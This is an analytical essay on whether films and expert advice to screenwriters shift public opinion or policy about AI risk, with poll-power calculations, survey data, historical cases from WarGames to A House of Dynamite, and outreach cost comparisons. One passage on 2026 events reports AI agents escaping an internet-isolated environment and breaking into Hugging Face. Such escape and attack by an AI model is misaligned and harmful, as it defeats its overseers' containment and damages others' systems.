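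Actors could read both versions of the scenes aloud over drawings, so no finished films would be needed. A rough recording would probably absorb people less than a finished episode, though, and so understate the effect of both versions. Writers who revise a script after talking to an expert already have a draft from before the conversation. The Science and Entertainment Exchange's non-disclosure agreements would make those drafts hard to get, but an AI safety group that pays for the advice could require writers to hand over both drafts.

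## Whether a shift in national opinion could be detected

A trial comparing two versions of a scene would measure opinion among its participants. Campaigners hope to change what a whole country believes, which is much harder to measure because most people will not have seen the film. Americans have become more worried about AI since 2022, but nobody can tell from national polls whether any film contributed.

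### Ten million viewers in a national poll

Suppose 10 million American adults, roughly the audience of *The Pitt*, watch a film about AI, and the share of them who hold a particular belief about AI rises by 10 percentage points. That would be a good result, slightly better than the average Rahmani and colleagues found for dramas, and it would mean the film had persuaded a million people. But the United States has about 267 million adults, so the viewers are only 3.75 per cent of them, and the national share would rise by 3.75 per cent of 10 points, or about 0.4 points.

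A typical poll can't detect a change that small. If 34 per cent of the country held the belief beforehand, a random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.34 × 0.66 / 1,000), or 2.9 points either way. Measuring a change requires two such polls, and the margin of error on the difference between them is about 4.2 points, eleven times the change the film caused.

A standard formula gives the number of people each poll would need:

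n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the public holding the belief before and after. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change. The square of their sum is 7.84. With p₁ = 0.34 and p₂ = 0.34375, p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) is about 0.45, and the squared difference between the shares is about 0.000014. Multiplying 7.84 by 0.45 and dividing by the squared difference gives about 250,000 people in each poll, or half a million interviews in total.

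A randomised experiment avoids the problem because everyone in one group watches the film. The shares are then 0.34 and 0.44, the second bracket is 0.47 and the difference squared is 0.01, so each group needs about 370 people. The national change is about 27 times smaller than the change among viewers, and the required sample grows with the square of that ratio.

A film might well have an effect smaller than 10 points. The average effect in Rahmani and colleagues' field experiments was equivalent to about 4 points.

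| Effect on viewers | Effect on national opinion (10 million viewers) | People per group in an experiment | People per national poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.4 points | 370 | 250,000 |
| 4 points | 0.15 points | 2,250 | 1.6 million |

Polls might not detect a film's effect on national opinion even if its audience were enormous. More than a third of Americans watched *The Day After*. If the film had changed a belief by 10 points among its viewers, national opinion would have moved by three or four points, and a comparison of two 1,000-person polls would miss a change of that size more often than not. Finding no change in the polls after a film is therefore very weak evidence that it didn't change its viewers' beliefs.

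Polling 250,000 people would cut the margin of error to about 0.2 points, but that margin covers only random sampling error. The result could easily move by more than 0.4 points just because slightly more young people or slightly fewer Republicans answered the second poll. Pollsters correct for such differences, but not perfectly.

The calculation also assumes that only viewers change their minds. If people who read about the film or argue about it with a friend who saw it also change their minds, the national effect is larger. An experiment that compares viewers with non-viewers would not measure this effect. News coverage probably accounted for much of the influence of *The Day After Tomorrow*, so the omission could matter.

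### Awareness of AI as an extinction risk

The longest series of surveys on unprompted awareness comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, which tested news items on Americans in 2023. The group's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" means existential risk) gives the results of one question it has asked five times. Respondents name the three events they think most likely to wipe out humanity in the next hundred years, in order of likelihood. Anyone who names AI, "robots" or "computers" counts as aware, but "technology" doesn't count.

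For each survey, the Observatory recruited 300 American adults fluent in English through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The margins of error in the table assume that each sample was random.

| Survey | Named AI | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7 per cent | ±3 points |
| April 2023 | 12 per cent | ±4 points |
| April 2024 | 15 per cent | ±4 points |
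| December 2025 | 24 per cent | ±5 points |
| Latest survey, 2026 | 34 per cent | ±5 points |

The rise since 2022 is far too large to be chance. The latest increase, from 24 to 34 per cent, is also probably real, though its true size could be from about 3 to 17 points. The Observatory's headline claim that the rise is accelerating is less certain. The previous increase was 9 points in twenty months, with a range of about 3 to 15, so the two ranges overlap heavily. The Observatory calls its conclusion about acceleration somewhat speculative.

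The level is less reliable than the trend. People who do paid studies online may come across AI more often than other Americans. The Observatory concedes that some participants don't take the questions seriously, and that 34 per cent is not a very meaningful number by itself. Otto, who wrote up the December 2025 survey, gave the same warning about the 24 per cent. Otto also thought then that majority support for regulation aimed specifically at extinction risk was still unlikely.

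Other pollsters get much higher figures when their questions mention the danger. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found 73 per cent of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A film that led more people to name AI unprompted would raise the Observatory's figure but might not change Quinnipiac's.

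The Observatory suggests that the latest rise came from faster progress in AI and from what it calls the "rogue AI summer" of 2026, along with the press attention it received. This is a guess, since the survey didn't ask people why they had named AI. The survey also couldn't have reliably detected a film's contribution. With 300 people in each survey, it would have missed the effect of a film that raised awareness by 10 points about three times in ten, even if every adult in the country had watched it.

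### *The AI Doc*

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* is the most prominent film of 2026 to put AI existential risk in front of a general audience. Because it is a documentary, it can test what a film can do with the subject, but not the effect of advising screenwriters. The director, Daniel Roher, who was about to become a father, asks people who build or criticise AI, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Eliezer Yudkowsky, what kind of world his child will live in. The film presents the danger directly and in experts' own words, so its effect should be easier to detect than that of a thriller that depicts a laboratory accurately.

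*The AI Doc* opened in 786 American cinemas on 27 March and had taken $1,271,825 by 9 April, according to The Numbers. At about $12 a ticket, that is roughly 106,000 viewers, or one adult in 2,500. If the film shifted a belief by 10 percentage points among them, it moved national opinion by 0.004 points. Detecting that change would take two polls with more than 2 billion respondents each.

Most of the audience probably saw the film later, at home. It went on sale for home viewing on 14 April. Films from its distributor, Focus Features, normally stream on Peacock for four months and then on Netflix for ten, and *The AI Doc* was due on Netflix in the United States on 15 September (Moore, *Sundance Documentary ‘The AI Doc’ Sets September Netflix Release*, 2026). That day the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group whose co-founders appear in the film, announced that "hundreds of millions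 of people" could now see it (Center for Humane Technology, *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms*, 2026). That is the number of people with access to the film, and far fewer watched it.

*The AI Doc* did not appear on Netflix's weekly list of its ten most-watched English-language films in either of its first two weeks. In the week of 14 September, *Shrek* took tenth place with 2.2 million views (The Futon Critic's *Netflix Top 10* (2026)). The following week, *Top Gun: Maverick* took it with 2.5 million, also according to The Futon Critic. *The AI Doc* can therefore have had at most 4.7 million Netflix views in its first thirteen days, and perhaps far fewer. Netflix calculates views by dividing the hours watched by the film's running time, so two people who watch a film together count as one view, as do two people who each watch half of it separately.

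Those figures leave out Peacock and rentals, for which no numbers are public, but they are enough to rule out the film as the main cause of the rise in awareness. A 10-point increase means nearly 27 million more adults. Even if everyone counted in the cinema and Netflix figures had named AI only because of the film, it would explain less than a fifth of the increase. Many of them must have worried about AI already, since they chose to watch a documentary about it.

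Nobody appears to have published a survey of the film's viewers. The Center for Humane Technology's campaign page for *The AI Doc* offers a discussion guide, a policy report and a movement to join, but no information about the audience. The group also asked supporters to host screenings, and hosts could have cheaply handed out a short questionnaire before and after the film, as researchers did in the Norwich cinema for *The Day After Tomorrow*. The results would have been weak evidence, but better than what is available now.

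### What else happened in 2026

The film was released on several services over six months, during a run of alarming news. In July, autonomous agents created by OpenAI researchers escaped from an environment that was supposed to cut them off from the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and took about 17,000 actions on its systems in two days. *New Instadoc Depicts AI Agents’ Unprecedented Hugging Face Cyberattack* (Pozirekides, 2026) gives these details and announces a second Netflix documentary, *AI Gone Wild*, a 27-minute reconstruction of the attack. The documentary came out on 12 October, so any survey of Netflix subscribers after that date would have to separate the effects of two films about dangerous AI and of the attack itself.

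Industry figures were issuing warnings of their own. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll in which about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk, and linked the result to those warnings. The story appeared on 16 September, one day after the film reached Netflix, but the interviews must have been finished before more than a handful of subscribers had watched it. The closeness of the two dates is therefore not evidence that the film influenced the result.

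The news could also have masked an effect of the film. The film may have prepared some viewers to take the Hugging Face attack seriously, in which case neither would have had the same effect alone. Roher and Tristan Harris, one of the film's interviewees, were still discussing it on American television and radio in October, and Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026) introduced the interview by mentioning the hacks and other incidents since the release. Many people will have heard about the film and the news in the same broadcast.

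Polls from 2026 disagree on whether opinion moved. Quinnipiac asked Americans twice whether AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. It published the first result on 30 March, three days after the film opened, and the second on 30 September, after the summer's incidents and the film's first two weeks on Netflix. In September 53 per cent expected more harm and 34 per cent more good, which the pollsters describe as little changed. These results probably differ from the Observatory's because the questions were different. A person can start to think of AI as a threat to humanity without changing their mind about whether it helps them at work.

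Political differences complicate the comparison further. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, from 45 to 44 per cent. If liberals were also more likely to watch *The AI Doc*, which seems plausible but which nobody has measured, its viewers would be more worried than other people even if the film had no effect. Researchers could adjust for politics, but not so easily for whatever has been making liberals in particular more worried.

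### Designs that could work

A useful test has to focus on people who see the film or compare places that had the same news but different exposure to the film. The table gives four designs, with estimates that assume 34 per cent of people hold the belief beforehand and that the film raises this by 10 percentage points among viewers. The costs cover only payments to participants, at $20 an hour for films and surveys, except in the scene comparison, which uses the $16.50 per person that Hou and colleagues paid. A researcher's salary for most of the time shown would be extra.

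| Design | What it would measure | People | Time | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole film against an unrelated film, follow-up after three months | Effect of the film on people who watch it | 2,000 | Six months | $84,000 |
| Random invitations to watch at home | Effect on people who accept an invitation | 3,600 | Three months | $55,000 |
| Polls in two regions with different release dates | Effect on a whole region, including news and conversation | 25,600 | Set by the release dates | $85,000 |
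| Scene with and without expert advice, follow-up after three months | Effect of the advice | 5,800 | Six months | $109,000 |

The first design needs only 740 people, and about $30,000, if researchers question them immediately afterwards. A follow-up requires more people because effects fade and participants drop out. If a quarter of the effect is gone after three months, as the averages in Rahmani and colleagues' analysis suggest, and a third of the participants don't answer the second questionnaire, each group has to start with about 1,000 people. A longer wait would require even more, since Howell's study of the film *The Age of Stupid* lost more than half of its participants within fifteen months. But three months is a reasonable minimum, because the motivation that film produced had vanished after ten weeks.

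#### Random invitations

In the second design, researchers recruit people for a general survey that includes a few questions on AI. They then offer a random half of them money or free access to watch the film at home. A month later they ask everyone the same questions again, including those who ignored the invitation. Suppose 50 per cent of the invited group and 5 per cent of the others watch the film. Because viewing differs by 45 percentage points, a 10-point effect on viewers appears as a 4.5-point difference between the groups' answers. Dividing 4.5 by 0.45 gives the effect on people who watched because they were invited.

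Researchers should compare everyone who received an invitation with everyone who didn't. Comparing only those who accepted with those who didn't would put the keenest people on one side and bring back the selection effect. Comparing the full groups requires a larger sample, about 1,800 people in each half, or about 9,000 in each half if only a quarter of the invited group watched.

The design suits *The AI Doc*, because it should be on Netflix in the United States until about July 2027. Researchers would have to check that people had watched it, perhaps with a few questions about the film like those the Norman Lear Center asked viewers of *The Pitt*. Paying people to watch would still make the setting somewhat artificial, though they would be at home and free to look at their phones.

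#### Different release dates

*The AI Doc* opened in New Zealand on 27 March but did not reach Australian cinemas until 14 May. For those seven weeks, the two similar countries had much the same international news, but only New Zealand had the film. A pollster could have asked the same question in both countries before 27 March and again just before 14 May, then subtracted the change in Australia from the change in New Zealand. Anything that affected both countries equally, such as a frightening story about an AI company, would cancel out.

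The method has the same weakness as a national poll, because it surveys everyone and few people saw the film. It also needs four polls instead of two, and each must be twice as large to offset the extra sampling error. For a film that reaches 3.75 per cent of a population, each poll would need about 500,000 people, a large share of the people in New Zealand. The estimate in the table assumes a much more popular drama, watched by a third of the region, and even that needs about 6,400 people per poll.

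A broadcaster or an organiser of local screenings could improve on a comparison between two countries by choosing at random which towns see a film first. Local events would then be as likely to affect one set of towns as the other. Publicity would still reach the towns that had to wait. Trailers and articles raised interest in *The Day After Tomorrow* before it opened, so people waiting for a film may already have changed their minds a little.

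#### Advised and unadvised scenes

Only the fourth design can answer an AI safety group's question, whether advice makes a difference, by comparing a writer's drafts from before and after a consultation. It needs about 1,100 people for each draft if researchers question them immediately, or about 2,900 for each with a three-month follow-up, assuming the same fading and losses as above. This is also the most expensive of the four designs.

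All four depend on asking the right questions. In September, Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, people using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing so on their own. Fifty-two per cent chose people using AI, and 33 per cent chose AI agents. A film could move some viewers from the first answer to the second without changing its viewers' overall level of worry. The second answer is closer to what most safety researchers want the public to understand. Researchers should include the Quinnipiac question and the Observatory's open question, and place both among questions on other subjects so that participants can't guess which answers the researchers want.

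## Films that reached presidents and ministers

Some supporters of expert advice think national opinion is the wrong thing to measure, because one president who watches a film may matter more than millions of other viewers. David Kirby, who interviewed film consultants, uses the term "WarGames effect" for films in which scientists show a frightening future that people can still prevent. The name comes from a 1983 thriller about computer hacking.

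Claims about officials are easier to check than claims about the public, because officials leave diaries and official papers, and their aides talk to journalists. These sources can show that an official saw a film and what they said about it, but rarely whether they would have acted differently without it.

### *WarGames* and the 1984 directive

In *WarGames*, a teenager hacks into the computer of NORAD, the military command that watches for missile attacks on North America, and nearly starts a world war. The best-known account of the film's influence is the journalist Fred Kaplan's *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016), which draws on interviews with participants and documents from President Reagan's library. The film's writers, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, had heard that a hacker could make a modem dial every number in an area code until another computer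 answered. They doubted that this would work on a military computer, so Lasker called the RAND Corporation, a think tank, which put him in touch with Willis Ware.

Ware had helped design the software for the real NORAD computer and had been warning about network security since 1967. He told the writers that some officers left a port open so they could work from home at weekends, and that anyone who dialled the right number could get in. His answer gave them the confidence to go ahead with the plot.

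*WarGames* opened on 3 June 1983, and Reagan watched it at Camp David the next night. Lasker recalled in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity* that he arranged the screening by ringing Nancy Reagan's office, since the Reagans had been regular guests at his parents' dinner parties when he was a child. Few scientific advisers will work with a screenwriter who has that kind of access to a president.

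The following Wednesday, at a meeting about nuclear arms talks, Reagan described the plot to his advisers and 16 members of Congress. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. According to Kaplan, Vessey returned a week later and told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". Fifteen months after that, Reagan signed a directive that gave the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, responsibility for protecting government computers and networks.

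The first part of this story is well documented. The Reagan Library lists *WarGames* as a film the Reagans watched on 4 June 1983. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was in the room, remembers Nancy Reagan asking whether it could happen, and he confirms that the president later raised the film with members of Congress. Vessey's answer is less certain because, according to U.S. Cyber Command's *CYBER 101* (2022), the Pentagon replied that something very similar had already happened in 1979. Reagan's own *Diary Entry* (1983) for the weekend mentions horse riding, a thunderstorm and a barbecue, but not the film.

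The link from the question to the directive is weaker. *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1999), a since-declassified NSA history, traces the directive to a struggle over which agency should control computer and communications security. The Pentagon had opened a computer security centre on 1 January 1981, before Reagan took office. The NSA's director had stalled a decision under President Carter, hoping that Reagan's people would give the agency more power, and a group of Reagan's National Security Council staff then pushed hard to do so.

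Johnson does not mention *WarGames* in this account. His list of causes is not wholly reliable either, because it includes the exposure of a Soviet spy ring whose leader was still at large when Reagan signed the directive. The directive's text is consistent with his history, though. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) replaced a Carter directive, continued the programmes begun under it, and dealt mainly with foreign spies.

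Some directive was therefore probably already coming. The film may have made it come sooner, or helped its supporters by interesting the president in the subject. The directive did not last long, because Congress objected to the NSA's new powers and in 1987 gave responsibility for most civilian computers to another agency.

The film's influence on Congress may have lasted longer. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, points out in New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) that members saw clips of it at hearings on hacking. The provisions they passed in 1984 grew into the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which is still the main American anti-hacking law. But Congress also had a real case to consider, since that summer the FBI had caught Milwaukee teenagers who had broken into computers at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory.

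According to the historian Stephanie Schulte, quoted in the essay *Is this a game, or is it real?*, every major American news organisation asked officials whether the plot could happen, as Reagan had. The Pentagon would probably have had to answer even if Reagan had not seen the film.

### Reagan's diary and *The Day After*

Four months later, on 10 October 1983, Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After*, about six weeks before ABC broadcast it. He wrote in his diary that the film was very effective and "left me greatly depressed". He did not know whether it would help the "anti nukes", but he concluded that the United States had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to make sure there was never a nuclear war.

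This is the clearest first-hand record of any film's effect on a president, and it shows that a film can upset a president without changing his policy. Gizmodo argues that Reagan took the film as support for the tough line he was already following. He did not cancel the new American missiles for Western Europe, and the Soviet Union left arms talks in Geneva in protest at them three days after the broadcast, according to a note published with his diary. Surveys taken on the evening of the broadcast suggest that most viewers didn't change their opinions on nuclear policy either.

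Reagan did later seek talks with the Soviet leaders, and Kirby reports a belief that the film got him thinking about nuclear controls. Other things could have had the same effect. Officials had already briefed him on American plans for nuclear war and the damage a Soviet attack could do to the country, in preparation for a 1982 exercise, the subject of the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*. American intelligence agencies then reported signs that Soviet leaders feared an attack. In documents that the National Security Archive (2013) released, Reagan responded "maybe they are scared of us" and wanted to meet them face to face to find out. Those intelligence reports were a more direct reason to meet Soviet leaders than the film was.

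Weinberg denies that films changed Reagan's views on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union, which he says the president had formed long before. As a loyal aide, he has a reason to say this, because being swayed by films would make Reagan look impressionable. But Weinberg also says that *WarGames* reinforced Reagan's commitment to getting rid of nuclear weapons, which fits the diary better than either a change of mind or no effect.

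### *Contagion* and Britain's vaccine orders

On 3 February 2021 Matt Hancock, the British health secretary, told LBC radio that *Contagion* had influenced his approach to Covid vaccines. He said the film showed that the greatest stress came after scientists had developed a vaccine, when people argued about who should get it first. He had therefore insisted on ordering enough for every adult in the country, according to ITV News' *Covid* (2021). BBC News' *Covid* reports that the film also led the government to set out its order of priority for vaccination early.

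An unnamed adviser supported part of this account, telling Sky News that Hancock "would keep referring to the end of the film" during the effort to buy vaccines. This is better evidence than Hancock's own recollection, but the adviser also spoke after the orders had turned out well and may have wanted to help him.

Hancock soon played down the film's role and told another programme that he had consulted numerous sources, according to The New European. The journalist Stephen Bush (2021) suggested in *Contagion helped Matt Hancock out of trouble* that Hancock praised the film so that he could talk about vaccines without drawing attention to failures outside his department.

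Britain would probably have ordered enough vaccines without *Contagion*. Other rich countries were also buying doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work, and Britain had a standing committee of experts to advise on who should be vaccinated first. The film may have made Hancock more insistent in meetings, which can matter when officials are arguing about money, but nobody has published minutes that would show whether it did.

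Hancock took a lesson about how people behave in a shortage, while the expert help Ian Lipkin has described was mostly about the virus and the science. It is unclear whether any scientist suggested the ending Hancock remembered.

### President Biden and the Entity

The only case that directly involves AI is the weakest. In *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), a sentient AI called the Entity sinks a submarine and kills its crew in the opening minutes. President Biden watched it at Camp David with Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, before he signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Reed said that if Biden had not already been concerned, "he saw plenty more to worry about" (Fortune, 2023).

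Reed's sentence is a conditional joke, and it leaves open whether the film changed anything. The A.V. Club's *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission* presented the film as the cause in its headline. In the months before the order, Biden had met his science advisers twice to discuss AI, raised it at two cabinet meetings and questioned technology executives and campaigners, according to The Independent. He had also seen fake videos of himself. Those meetings would account for the order even if he had never seen the film.

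Biden does not seem to have explained what he took from the film. For a campaigner on AI existential risk, that matters more than whether the film worried him, because the Entity is the kind of malevolent machine that Emilia Javorsky complains about. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025.

### The Pentagon's memo on *A House of Dynamite*

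In Kathryn Bigelow's *A House of Dynamite* (2025), someone launches a nuclear missile at Chicago and the American interceptors miss it. The film's defence secretary complains that a $50 billion system has only a 50 per cent chance of success, according to TheWrap's *Pentagon Insists 'A House of Dynamite' Nuclear Attack Is 'Vastly Different'*. The Missile Defense Agency, which runs the real system, circulated an internal memo about the film on 16 October 2025, and Bloomberg obtained it.

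The memo's stated purpose was to keep the agency's leaders from being "surprised" if the subject came up, The Japan Times (2025) reported. In it, the agency argued that the film was inaccurate because current interceptors had hit their targets in every test for more than a decade, and that the 50 per cent figure came from earlier prototypes. The agency also said that the story "reinforces the need" for missile defence, according to NewsNation's *Pentagon slams Netflix's 'A House of Dynamite' over defense missile portrayal*.

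Critics of missile defence used the film as well. Laura Grego, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, wrote in *A House of Dynamite Gets It Right* (2025) that the film was right and the Pentagon wrong, though she called the full answer more nuanced. In a letter published by his office, Senator Markey said the film was consistent with the public record and challenged the agency's claim about its tests.

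The film led officials to write a memo and a senator to write a letter, but there is no sign yet that it changed what the government does. The direction of any effect is hard to predict. RAND's *'House of Dynamite' and Where U.S. Missile Defense Goes from Here* (2025) suggests that the film could increase interest in better missile defences, which Trump had ordered months before its release. A film about a dangerous AI could likewise lead some officials to conclude that companies should slow down, and others that the United States must build such a system before China does.

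### Why successes give no success rate

These are some of the best cases that supporters have, and they are famous because the films seemed to influence someone in power. Ministers have little reason to tell reporters about films that didn't influence them. The same few stories could therefore exist whether one advised film in twenty influences an official or one in twenty thousand.

The Reagan Library's list of films that Reagan watched as president has about 360 entries over eight years, including *Tootsie* and *Ghostbusters*. *WarGames* is the one that people usually credit with a directive. The list can't show how often films succeed in influencing a president, because most of these films were not meant to influence anyone and the list is incomplete. It leaves out *The Day After*, which Reagan's diary shows that he saw. Open Culture (2015) reports that Presidents Nixon, Carter and Reagan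 watched about 2,000 films between them. Its other example of a film that gripped a president is *Patton*, which obsessed Nixon during the Vietnam War.

To work out how often expert advice on films changes policy, a researcher would have to start with every script on which experts advised for that purpose. They would then need to find out how many became films, how many of those an official with the right powers saw, and what that official did differently. The Science and Entertainment Exchange's records would be a good place to start, if its non-disclosure agreements allowed it.

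The supporters' argument that one rare success can make up for many failures depends on the successes being real. In each of these cases, the policy was already under way or had other strong causes, so the film deserves at most some of the credit.

The people who told these stories also had reasons to make them striking. Kaplan's article appeared shortly before his book on the history of cyber war. Hancock was defending his record, and Reed was giving journalists something lighter to report on the day of a long, technical order.

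### Whether the films had to be accurate

Ware's advice seems to have mattered a great deal to the story of *WarGames*, because Reagan had the plot checked. If General Vessey had reported that nobody could dial into a military computer, the matter would have ended there. The film was heavily dramatized, and its war room was far more exciting than the real one the writers visited, but the one point Vessey had to check was true.

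*A House of Dynamite* suggests something similar. Bigelow and her writer avoided formal cooperation with the Pentagon but used technical advisers and former officials, according to a summary by the aggregator Particle, *Pentagon Memo Challenges Netflix Thriller's Missile-Defense Portrayal as Bigelow, Experts Push Back*. Markey could quote the film against the agency because the failure rate in the script came from real tests, whereas the agency could have easily dismissed an invented figure.

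Accuracy is less clearly necessary when nobody checks a film's claims. By Reed's account, the Entity added to Biden's worries without an expert vouching for it. Kirby credits *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, both released in 1998, with making people take asteroids seriously, and links them to public hearings on the subject. *Armageddon* is notorious for its bad science, but the films opened within weeks of each other, so nobody can tell whether the more careful *Deep Impact* had more effect.

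An official who is open to fiction may also be open to bad ideas. Bankston argues that Reagan's plan for a missile shield in space owed a good deal to the science fiction writers Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle. The government spent billions of dollars on it and got very little in return. But Niven and Pournelle influenced Reagan by sending him reports and policy proposals, so their case is better evidence that access to a president matters than that stories do.

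Ware had that kind of access as well. He sat on the NSA's scientific advisory board and had urged the agency to take on computer security in the 1960s. He was also an old friend of Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who drafted the answer to Reagan's question. The president's question therefore went to someone the film's adviser had already convinced. An AI safety group that wants a film to work the same way would need to have already persuaded the officials who will be asked whether the plot is possible, and it could do that without waiting for a film.

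## What it costs compared with direct outreach

An AI safety group that spends money on screenwriters can't spend the same money on its own videos, on popular YouTubers or on meetings with lawmakers. One way to compare these options is to estimate what each costs per person persuaded. For advice on a film or series, the estimate is a simple division:

cost per person persuaded = spending ÷ (viewers × share changed × share that lasts × chance that the advice made the difference)

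The share changed is the proportion of viewers who adopt a belief about AI because of the story, and the share that lasts is the proportion of those who still hold it months later. The final term accounts for the chance that the writer would have told the same story without an expert.

Suppose a group spends $170,000, as much as the Future of Life Institute gave Hollywood, Health & Society, and this leads to one storyline with 5 million viewers. Suppose also that 2 per cent of viewers change a belief, close to the 2.2-point gain in knowledge that Valente and colleagues estimated for a minor storyline in *ER*, and that half of them keep the new belief. That makes 5,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 50,000 people. If the storyline depended entirely on the advice, the cost was $3.40 per person. If there was only a one-in-ten chance that it did, the expected number falls to 5,000 people and the cost rises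 to $34 each.

| Viewers who change their minds | Advice was decisive | One chance in ten | One chance in a hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | $3.40 | $34 | $340 |
| 0.2 per cent | $34 | $340 | $3,400 |

If the effect is ten times smaller, the cost is ten times higher, and the field experiments don't rule out an effect that small. The share of the effect that lasts could range from about three-quarters, as in Rahmani and colleagues' analysis, to almost none, as with the motivation that *The Age of Stupid* produced.

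The least certain input is the chance that the advice made the difference, because nobody has measured it. That chance was close to zero for Shanahan's work on *Ex Machina*, and much higher for the telephone call that gave the writers of *WarGames* the confidence to go ahead. The trial comparing advised and unadvised scenes would help, but paying its participants would cost nearly two-thirds as much as the grant.

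The calculation also assumes that the film gets made, and many scripts never do. But a grant usually pays for many consultations. If the same $170,000 led to five storylines of this size, each figure in the table would fall by 80%.

The calculation is very different for a researcher who only answers a call from the Science and Entertainment Exchange. Suppose the hour is worth $200 and has a one in a hundred chance of changing a storyline of this size. The expected number of people persuaded is then 500, at 40 cents each. If the chance is one in a thousand, the cost is $4 each. Answering writers' calls could therefore be good value even if running a programme to attract those calls is not, although the Exchange's funders still have to pay its staff.

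### Quality-adjusted viewer minutes

For direct outreach, the best-known cost measure counts attention, not belief. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, wanted a unit that donors could use to compare AI safety projects, as global health charities compare the cost of a year of healthy life. They proposed the quality-adjusted viewer minute, or QAVM:

QAVM = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

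The first three terms give the total time people spent watching. Where a creator did not supply data, Abramovitch assumed that the average viewer watched 33 per cent of a video. The other three are weights:

- Qa is the quality of the audience. It is 1 for a person chosen at random from the whole world, and Abramovitch suggests that it might reach a billion for an audience made up only of the American president.
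- Qf is the fidelity of the message, meaning how much a minute of the video is worth beside a minute of an average video by Robert Miles, a long-established YouTuber on AI safety.
- Qm is the alignment of the message with what the evaluator wants people to hear. It runs from −1 to 1.

For example, suppose a ten-minute video gets a million views and people watch a third of it on average. That is 3.3 million viewer minutes, and multiplying by weights of 4, 0.5 and 1 gives 6.6 million QAVM. If the video cost $30,000, it produced 220 QAVM per dollar. Abramovitch counted the creators' unpaid time as a cost and subtracted what they earned from advertising and sponsors.

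Good channels produced between 150 and 300 QAVM per dollar. The leaders were AI Species, which makes videos about dangerous AI, and The Cognitive Revolution, an interview podcast. Both earn money from their content. Rational Animations, which makes cartoons, had the most views but came eighth because it had spent about $4.4 million, more than all the others combined. Well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes did better than long podcasts or very short clips.

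Abramovitch compared these results with paying people to watch. At the world's average income, a dollar would buy 10 minutes of somebody's time. Spent on YouTube advertising or a Super Bowl commercial, it would buy about 8 minutes, though the Super Bowl figure rises to 24 with a threefold weight for its mostly American audience. The comparison isn't like for like, because only the Super Bowl figure includes any of the weights used for the channels. Mox, a San Francisco workspace that planned a fellowship for video makers, put the unweighted figure for AI safety videos at about 120 viewer minutes per dollar, which is still far more than advertising buys.

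On the same unweighted measure, the result for the imaginary drama depends heavily on how much of the viewing is credited to the adviser. If five million people watch for an hour, that is 300 million viewer minutes, or about 1,760 per dollar. If the adviser influenced only five minutes of the episode, the figure is 147, similar to a YouTube channel. If there was also only a one-in-ten chance that the advice mattered, it falls to 15, less than twice what advertising would buy.

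### Objections to counting minutes

Some of the underlying data were badly wrong. In a comment on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, the forum version of the article, Miles calculated that his work was 12 to 15 times as cost-effective as Abramovitch had estimated. He had received about $300,000 in funding, not $1 million, and most of the viewing of his work was on another channel, Computerphile. Chen answered that the $1 million was meant to include the value of unpaid time. Michaël Trazzi, who posts clips about AI on TikTok, found that the estimate of his viewers' time was too low by a factor of ten.

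The quality weights are personal judgements, as Abramovitch says. Abramovitch gave Trazzi's YouTube channel a combined weight of 0.2, while Trazzi's own estimate was 2.7. Miles's audience got the highest weight, 12, partly because all of the roughly 50 people Abramovitch asked which AI safety YouTubers they watched mentioned Miles. Most were visitors to Mox or to a regular social evening in San Francisco. Their answers may show who inspires future AI researchers, but are a poor guide to who informs the public. A group that wants to change national opinion should probably give a nurse in Ohio the same weight as a computer science student.

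Michael Dickens, another commenter, doubted that the hundredth minute of watching does as much as the first. He ranked the channels by views per dollar instead of minutes per dollar, and Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217, six times as many as the next channel. Abramovitch replied that nobody takes action because of a video shorter than a minute. Neither had evidence about what viewers believed afterwards.

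The most serious problem is that people can watch a video without changing what they believe. An early critic compared counting viewer minutes to counting the mosquito nets a charity hands out, when the aim is to prevent malaria. On Manifund, the funding platform where Chen works, a student asked for $14,800 to test the link between watching and believing. The student would have shown videos to about 80 people at eight watch parties in Berkeley and assessed how well they understood the material. That is a sensible use of the money, though people who attend these parties probably know more about AI than most voters.

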